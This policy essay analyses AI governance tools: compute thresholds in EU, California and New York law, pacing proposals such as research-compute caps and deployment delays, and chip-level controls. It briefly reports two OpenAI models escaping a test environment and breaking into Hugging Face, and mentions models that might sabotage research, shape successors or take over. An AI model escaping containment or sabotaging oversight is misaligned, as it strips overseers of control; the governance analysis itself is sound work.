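With r = 3, t is 2.1 years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, which makes r about 2.5 and t about two and a half years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that r was about 4, which makes t 20 months. These figures are old for this field, and the current rate is probably higher. METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before suggests this, although the speedup reflects growing compute as well as better methods. At r = 10, better algorithms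 would make up the difference between California's threshold and the EU's in a year.

Individual models can depart from the trend by much more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token, so N in the formula is 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek nonetheless reported that V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek because Meta had chosen a simple design. Still, an official relying on the EU threshold alone would have covered Llama but missed V3, the stronger model.

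Chips are getting cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. With efficiency also tripling each year, a capability that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4 million two years later. By then many more developers could afford it, and a 10^26 threshold would cover none of them.

Training compute also doesn't measure gains made after training. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and it solves more hard problems when it has more time. A user who pays for a hundred times as much computation can get a much better answer from the same weights, but the official FLOP count stays the same. Better supporting software has a similar effect, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows.

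The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason is easier to count, and the EU, California and New York all include it. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024. They wanted to count only pre-training, the initial large run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers would have had to recalculate after every update. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth five to twenty times as much pre-training compute. At the upper end, a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would perform like an unimproved one with 4 × 10^25. Their advice was also soon out of date, because in July 2025 xAI presented its model Grok 4 as having had about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. A count of pre-training alone would have missed about half the operations. The legislators made the better choice, although even a complete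 count doesn't measure how much the extra training improved the model.

Distillation, or training a small "student" model on a large model's answers, is a bigger gap. Unless the answers are publicly available, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate them toward the student's total, but not the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 3 × 10^23. The student's official total is 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth of the EU threshold, even if the large model took more than 10^26 to train.

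The New York State Senate's original text covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student model in this example costs less than $1 million, so even that clause would not have covered it. The amendment repealed the whole article, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a new definition that uses the 10^26 figure.

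Other people can also change a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Undoing a model's refusal training takes a tiny fraction of that, so the one-third rule usually exempts people who remove safeguards along with thousands of harmless small projects.

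### How many models each threshold covers

Efficient models fall below a fixed threshold, while growing budgets push more and more other models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

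| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by end of year | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

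Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the 90% interval. However, they had fitted the model to data that included those years, which makes the check weaker evidence. Their database lists only notable models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for the 10^25 threshold, which will be far below the frontier by 2028.

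The growing number of models adds to the work of the EU's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The median forecast of 77 models by the end of the year is about two per person. The real workload is lighter because some of these models are not on the EU market, and the Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one pre-training run as a single model. But the forecast number of models more than doubles by 2028.

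The last row of the table shows a way to keep the number steady. Every three months, a regulator could look up the largest training run so far and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next quarter would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may prefer to keep secret, but the regulator could publish the threshold without naming the model.

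A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload stable because it stops covering older capabilities. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler report, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year, then the ratio between the two grows twelvefold a year. A capability that only the largest model has today would drop out of the covered range in about 11 months. That is acceptable if the capability is dangerous because it is new and nobody has prepared defences. It makes little sense for help with a biological weapon, which is as dangerous from the fiftieth model as from the first and is by then available to more people.

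### A first filter and what comes after it

The best-known case against these rules is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support them. At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the evidence. Cleaner data, better designs and improvements after training can all raise capability without a matching rise in compute. Risk also depends on who uses a model and for what.

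One of Cohere's examples is that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. But compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which was about 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B and 3.5 trillion for Falcon. This puts their training compute at about 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which means the better model used about a fifth as much. It was also seven months newer, so part of the difference is due to general improvement in efficiency. The example supports frequent updates to the threshold more clearly than it supports abandoning compute as the measure.

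Cohere also warns that developers will game the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that some may stop training just below it and release models that are more prone to error. This seems unlikely to matter much while the duties are light. Compute is expensive, so developers already try to use as little as they can, and the cost of a notice and some tests is small compared with a $70 million training run. Gaming would matter much more if crossing the threshold delayed a model by a year.

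Heim and Koessler accept most of the technical criticism but argue that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out the few models to examine, then use more precise measures to decide what safeguards each one needs. They compare this to the EU rule that online platforms must assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has found a problem. They also argue that duties should be lighter and more provisional when the measure that triggers them is cruder.

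Heim and Koessler's second stage consists mainly of capability evaluations. If those come too late or are inconclusive, the compute threshold may identify the right models to test, but everyone still has to wait for an answer, just as under an if-then commitment. Heim and Koessler do allow compute to trigger precautionary safeguards, provided that the developer can drop them if they later prove unnecessary. This exception matters more when evaluation lags far behind capability, but it could then take years to show that the safeguards are unnecessary. The temporary safeguards would in effect become permanent, and their only basis would be training compute, a crude proxy that was supposed to start the inquiry.

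### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to companies rather than to individual models, for instance to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves, such as how it protects its model weights or what it lets its models do inside the company before release.

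A threshold based on a developer's spending avoids several of the problems with counting operations. Nobody has to decide whether a new version is a new model. A distilled model is covered if a covered company makes it, and a large developer that discovers a more efficient method stays covered. A start-up with $2 billion and no sales would be covered as soon as it spent enough, whereas a revenue test would not cover it. Under California's law, by contrast, even a very rich company would have no obligations if it reached the frontier without training a model above 10^26 FLOP.

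A spending test would miss a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply, and such teams become more likely as the cost of a given capability falls. It could also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software, unless the law applies only to developers of general-purpose models. Companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count spending across the whole group. A company test is probably better than a compute threshold for risks that arise first at the frontier, including those from a developer's own use of its models, but neither works for long against dangers that persist as a capability becomes cheap.

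### The cost in precision and legitimacy

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more harmless models and misses more dangerous ones. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that large numbers of models probably exceed the EU threshold, while DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models but miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two thirds annually to keep covering that capability, and they would have to regulate a growing number of ever smaller developers.

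The rules do better on authority and even-handedness. Elected legislatures made them, and two developers with the same compute count get the same treatment, whatever officials think of them. Developers can choose their own method of estimating compute, but a dispute over that estimate is easier to settle than one over a red-teaming exercise.

The reasons behind the numbers are weaker. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that the EU and the US chose different thresholds and explained neither in detail. The European Commission says nobody yet understands the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP well enough. That was a good reason in 2023, when few models were that large, but it gets weaker with every such model that people use without incident. France and Germany asked to raise the number to help local firms, a reason unrelated to risk. The California Legislature, in *California SB 53* (2025),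 at least admitted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. It also ordered a review of the definition by January 2027.

A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is well behind the frontier and can fairly ask why the EU singles it out. The Commission can answer that the developer may rebut the presumption. That answer is probably good enough if the developer only has to notify and run tests, but it would be a poor one if the developer had to keep its model off the market while it made its case.

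## Caps on research compute and delays on using new models

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would slow AI developers down, whereas a compute threshold only brings them under the law. Some would limit the share of compute that a company may spend on making AI models more capable, known as capabilities R&D. Others would make a company wait before using a new model in its own research. Both kinds of rule would apply whether or not anyone had found a model dangerous.

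Caps on research compute and delays on using new models are meant to achieve pacing, the deliberate delay of the date at which developers reach a given level of capability. Pacing would shrink the evaluation lag, measured in capability. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month study falls behind by a factor of about 5.7. If slower development stretched the doubling time to 7.2 months, the factor would be only 2.4, even if evaluators worked no faster.

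### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

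The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, not to pause. Deseret News (2026), which counted 1,376 signatures in August, missed this distinction and described the letter as a simple request to slow development until humans can control the models. The passage it quoted says only that society "may need the option to buy time". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which likewise places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The signatures are therefore good evidence that people in the industry want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular cap today.

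Companies want government help because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, who can't check whether it has slowed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds a political reason to work out the details early. He expects politicians to want a slowdown soon, and thinks they will shut down a lab or two or ban new models if nobody has designed a careful slowdown by then.

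### Conditional and unconditional pacing

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland (2026), one of its researchers, distinguishes two kinds of pacing in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Under unconditional pacing, the same restriction applies all the time, such as a 10% cap on the share of compute that goes to AI research. Under conditional pacing, the restriction applies only while some condition holds, such as a model exceeding a capability threshold or failing a risk assessment. Lifland calls pacing "quasi-conditional" if a regulator adjusts the restriction from time to time without announcing beforehand what would prompt a change.

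IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as new applications. This if-then commitment depends on establishing in time that a company has crossed a threshold. METR's investigation at Anthropic did not settle whether the company had crossed its own threshold for faster research, so an official who needed a clear answer would not have one.

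Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the choice to driving towards a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover adds that a company's research can be dangerous before a model exists to assess, since thieves can take its algorithms and use them elsewhere. Unconditional pacing deals with both problems, but it slows everyone down even if the danger turns out to be far away. The AI Futures Project itself considers a maximum risk threshold the best long-run rule, provided that competent assessors exist to apply it.

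### How compute allocation disclosures work

A cap on research compute is useful only if outsiders can check how a company divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose this division, and describes four steps.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips and the GPU-hours it uses (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). For a research job, the log records the owner, the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's job, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will use the result for training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

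The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. It also sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and people. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities R&D, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments with algorithms, preparing data, training, and running AI agents that assist with any of these. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company before and after it shifts compute away from research.

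| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, so the company's total is 66% without pacing and 20% with it.

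The company next publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capabilities R&D, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a company has disguised a capabilities project that uses 10% of this compute, the chance that 30 independent draws include it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. For a project that uses 1%, the chance is only 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description. Dean and Larsen want companies to put the figures first in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements have more serious legal consequences.

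Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland explains that the auditor has to establish that the logged jobs are what the company claims and that the company isn't running others on chips outside the log. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would work against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might really be using 21%.

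### The 15% cap and the year it would buy

In the blog version of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap on capabilities R&D starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. One candidate is the AI Futures Project's own longer plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes that plan as delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

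Companies use research compute to run experiments, run AI agents that do research, and train new models. A company cut to a quarter of its compute would still do research at more than a quarter of its original speed, because it would drop its least promising experiments first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

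If the same relationship holds for cuts, it allows a rough check on the estimate of a one-year delay. Cutting research compute from 66% to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. The square root of 4.4 is 2.1, so research would run at slightly less than half speed. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise have begun in January 2028, a year after the cap took effect, it would instead begin about 25 months after the cap. That 13-month delay is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate.

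The same arithmetic gives different delays under different assumptions. If the explosion were only six months away when the cap began, the cap would delay it by less than seven months. If it were three years away, the delay would be more than three years, assuming the cap lasted that long. If companies cheated by spending 21% on capabilities while reporting 15%, the 13-month delay would shrink to about nine months.

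A cap set as a fixed percentage of total compute also lets the absolute amount of research compute grow. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, its research compute would return to its pre-cap level after about 13 months. Without the cap, it would have had 4.4 times as much by then.

Existing models provide some evidence for the link between compute and progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each time training compute was multiplied by a given factor, the time horizon grew by a roughly constant factor, and the relationship was the same in both families. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This no longer holds if AI starts to accelerate its own software research without needing more chips, which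 is the situation in which people most want a cap to work.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A regulator can get a similar effect by requiring companies to spend compute on other things. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that at least 70% should go to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities R&D, a third of what the 15% cap would allow. In their modelling, they assumed that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities R&D would. The minimums started at "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving models, which a government could enforce by making companies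 spend all their compute on serving customers.

Publication is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may then keep their best algorithms out of their safety experiments to avoid revealing them to competitors, and safety research on outdated algorithms is less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum to 25% once the arrangement worked.

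Safety research could also use compute that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most about one more percentage point.

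This result weakens the case for a cap, because it implies that slowing the frontier adds little once safety researchers have enough compute. But the 75% and 25% are assumptions, and the reductions depend on how much safety knowledge extra compute produces, which nobody has measured. Slower development would also give lawmakers and defenders more time, regardless of progress in safety research.

### Delays on using new models for research

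A deployment delay forbids using a new model for a stated purpose until a fixed time has passed. Lifland and colleagues propose limiting the models companies can use for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could still use new models immediately.

Time horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so a six-month-old model has about a third of the newest model's time horizon, and a nine-month-old model has about a sixth. The gap would narrow as the delay slowed progress. The more AI contributes to AI research, the more the rule would slow it, so people who expect an intelligence explosion should expect a large effect and sceptics a small one. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would get each model months before the company's own researchers did, which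 would give outsiders time to discover its problems.

Enforcing a delay requires much of the same oversight as enforcing a cap. Lifland notes that auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model, and that researchers weren't getting around the restriction by using the version sold to customers or a competitor's model. They would also need to decide what counts as help with AI research. A programmer could presumably ask a new model to fix a payroll system, but a request to fix the software that schedules training runs is harder to classify.

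In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), rate caps on research compute as about as good as delays on using new models, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research as soon as it starts, while a delay has less effect at first and more later, when models contribute more to research. Politics aside, they would combine the two, but they think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is significantly more feasible. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, who prefers blocking internal use of new models, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment.

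*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a much shorter delay, meant to leave time for safety testing. A company would have to wait a fixed number of days before using a new version of a model internally for anything except that testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. It would begin when the company files the version's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights, with an auditor. The company could continue training in the meantime, because a ban on training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Ninety days is plenty for METR's automated tests, but probably not enough for a laboratory trial with novices.

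### Blurred lines and gaming

Much research makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and improves the product. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can sort such work perfectly. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as something else, and they ignore work that uses very little compute. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave the company no compute for safety research or customers.

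Their approach makes cheating harder but is less precise. Under a 15% cap, a safety team whose work also improves capabilities has to compete for compute with the company's most profitable projects, so some of the most useful safety research could get too little. Lifland and colleagues suggest publishing the research, which avoids this problem for any work that a company can reveal without serious harm.

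Leicht accepts that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on, but objects that they seem fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen partly agree. They worry most about companies using compute outside the audited total or misclassifying research, which they note can happen without any intent to deceive. They propose stronger audits and explicit statements from companies that they aren't doing these things, which would make it easier to hold someone responsible. A company can also comply honestly and still progress faster than intended by getting more out of each experiment.

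Lifland and colleagues would deal with that by having the government measure capabilities and tighten the limits if models improved too quickly. The policy would then depend on evaluation again, but the evaluation would be less demanding. The government would need to know whether models in general were improving faster than planned, which a rough trend can show even when it is unclear whether any one model can help to make a weapon. The limits would also stay in force while the evaluators worked.

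### Progress saved up for later

Slowing one part of development may only delay progress. If a law delays large training runs but researchers keep improving algorithms, the next permitted run will use all the improvements at once. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and warns that capability could jump suddenly and that thieves could get the improvements before the developer has used them. He therefore prefers to restrict research as well as training. A cap on all capabilities R&D does this, because experiments count towards it.

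The chips are harder to deal with, because when a 15% cap ended, a company could move its compute back from customers to research and have 4.4 times as much for research within days. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that AI revenue pays for further investment. A complete halt would reduce that revenue, so companies would probably buy fewer chips and have less compute for catching up afterwards. A cap that shifts compute to customers is tolerable to industry because it could keep the revenue coming in, but companies could spend that revenue on more chips, which would make ending the cap more dangerous. Lifting the cap in stages would help, if the government could still enforce it.

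### Competition with China

Slowing American companies could let Chinese ones overtake them. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it may reach nine. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so slower American progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, and the US could speed up again if that seemed imminent. China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a company that raced ahead might lose its lead to theft. On this view, a slower pace with better security could leave the US further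 ahead.

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the more important American advantage is compute, where the US leads China by about nine to one. The US could slow its research to match China's pace and still have far more AI at work in its economy and armed forces. He adds that pacing may slow progress less than it seems to, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

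Whether his figures support a 15% cap depends on whether they are applied to countries or to companies. If America has nine times China's total compute and Chinese companies spend 66% of theirs on capabilities, American companies under the cap would together still have about twice as much research compute (9 × 15% = 1.35, against 0.66). But rival American companies don't pool their research, and Parrack puts one leading American lab's compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Under the cap, that lab would have only 80% of its counterpart's research compute (3.5 × 15/66). By the square-root rule, its research would be about 11% slower, and it would lose a little over a month of its lead each year, before counting anything the Chinese lab copied. That loss is tolerable for a year or two. To match its counterpart's research compute, the American lab would need a cap of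 about 19%.

The position is worse if China concentrates its chips, an objection that Parrack also considers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough compute for one lab to match the Americans, and that China has had enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs. If half of China's compute went to a single research project, that project would have 0.5 units. An American company with a quarter of the American total would have 2.25 units, and 15% of that is 0.34, a third less than the Chinese project would have. CSIS expects frontier training to need millions of chips by 2030, which would presumably make concentrating enough chips in one project harder.

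Parrack's argument also depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the US tightens the controls and keeps its advantage, and another in which loopholes let Chinese companies catch up. A cap would be much riskier in the second scenario. Anthropic competes with those companies and has an interest in the controls, but Parrack's argument depends on them regardless.

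A deployment delay that applied only to a developer's internal use would let a Chinese company with access to a newly released American model use it for AI research nine months before the American developer could. elifland and romeo also consider a uniform delay that would cover external use, but developers would then have to detect which customers were doing AI research, including those hiding it.

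### Who bears the slowdown

A cap on capabilities R&D slows work on medicine and mathematics as well as work that makes models better at breaking into computers. It does nothing about dangerous models that already exist, and a company that caught a model trying to sabotage its research could keep using that model while staying under the 15% cap. Lifland and colleagues add that a constant cap provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer to have that time later, when going too fast is riskier and AI can help more with safety research. A nine-month delay is better timed because it has more effect as models become more useful to researchers.

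Caps are more even-handed, since every covered company faces the same percentage. Lifland and colleagues argue that a government could not easily use such a rule to punish a company it disliked, and that a violation would be easier to prove than a biased risk assessment. But the same percentage can affect companies very differently. A company with millions of customers can sell the compute it takes out of research, while a start-up with no product yet would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them to a competitor. Exempting start-ups would bring back the problem of the small developer with a dangerous model.

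The case for pacing AI development is that the whole field is moving faster than evaluators and lawmakers can follow, so a developer can't rebut it by showing that its own model is harmless. Leicht points out that someone could accept this argument while opposing most safety requirements. The argument is a reason to slow every developer down, but not to set the cap at 15% instead of 30%. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could require companies to pace development almost immediately, although some of the measures may need approval from Congress. Without that approval, officials would have uncertain legal authority to order companies to give up most of their research.

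## Controls built into AI chips

A cap on research compute depends on a company's own records, and an auditor will struggle to find chips the company has left out. Hardware-enabled controls would move part of this checking into the chips. They are functions in an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) that report, limit or verify how people use the chip.

Two American research institutes developed the idea of building controls into AI chips in early 2024. RAND wrote about "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms", and CNAS (2024) introduced "on-chip governance" as an alternative to ever broader export controls. CNAS warned that broad controls are hard to enforce, may alienate partner countries, and could push American firms out of chip supply chains.

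### Why put a rule in a chip

Thieves can't copy chips the way they can copy a model's weights, and only a few companies can run the factories that make advanced ones. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors in 2023. A government can therefore get a function added to millions of chips, wherever they end up, by working through a handful of designers and manufacturers.

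A chip can also count its operations without a finding of danger, whether it is training a harmless chatbot or a model that can help build a weapon, so an ambiguous biology test doesn't delay the count. A control in the chip might still be useful when the danger is found late. If someone steals the weights before evaluators recognise the danger, the developer's filters no longer help, but the thief still needs chips to run the model. This argument is stronger for large models than for small ones, which run on a few chips that a thief can easily get.

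### Location checks by signal delay

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner can fake them. The alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of T milliseconds puts the chip at a distance of at most

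d = 300 × T / 2 km.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

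A slow answer proves much less, because even a nearby chip may take 30 milliseconds to answer over a congested network. An owner can make a chip look further away, but can't make it look closer without stealing its key. With the key, a cheap device in Malaysia could answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The check is too imprecise to be much use near a border, since every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. It also can't show who is using the chip, so if a Chinese company rents computing time in Malaysia over the internet, the chips it uses will still pass every location check.

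Of these controls, location checks are the closest to general use. Engineers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). The think tank IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, according to its *Location Verification for AI Chips*. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious and calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". A chip that never responds may be in China or in a warehouse, and CSET recommends adding physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It found this combination more robust than video inspections or inventory software, but expects it mainly to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive.

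### Signed reports of what a chip ran

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own state. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate can check that the report came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered the report. The person requesting the report sends a new random number, which the chip must also sign, so the chip's owner can't reuse an old report.

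Nvidia's H100 can already sign reports about its firmware and settings, which cloud customers use to check that their provider hasn't tampered with a machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes similar reports about training. For example, chips could sign hashes of a model's weights at intervals during a run. An auditor could then repeat a few randomly chosen segments and check whether each produces the next recorded hash. The same functions could help protect the weights and training data from theft. But verifying an entire frontier run across tens of thousands of chips is a much larger engineering task than checking one chip's firmware.

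Attestation could settle some disputes under a cap on research compute, such as whether a logged job ran the program the company named, but not what the job was for. If a company trains one model to plan deliveries and another to break into computers, the chips may run the same training program for both, so the auditor would have to look at the data to tell them apart. Signed reports from 50,000 chips also can't rule out that the company has another 10,000 running something else. To check for those, the auditor needs a complete register of chips, which location checks could help keep accurate.

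### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless its owner regularly installs a new licence. The regulator signs each licence for a particular chip and a fixed amount of use. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it has not used that licence before, and counts down until the allowance runs out. It does this without a network connection, so a smuggler can't avoid the control by keeping the chip offline.

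A chip that needs a licence to run will eventually stop if the regulator loses track of it, though the licence doesn't show what the chip has computed. How soon it stops depends on how much use each licence allows. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically get perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, if a smuggler took 10,000 H100s just after each received a 90-day licence, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations before the licences expired, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Shorter licences would limit this, but would also leave honest owners more exposed to any failure in the licensing office.

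A basic licensing system could run on existing chips. The chips would need to verify their firmware, prevent owners from going back to an older version, and have secure memory for recording which licences they have used. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these features, and one estimate put the development time at about a year. However, a sophisticated physical attack on a firmware-based system may have to defeat only one part of the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across future chips, each of which would check the licence separately and block essential functions without one. This would be much harder to defeat, but nobody has yet made chips with this design.

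### Limits on linking chips together

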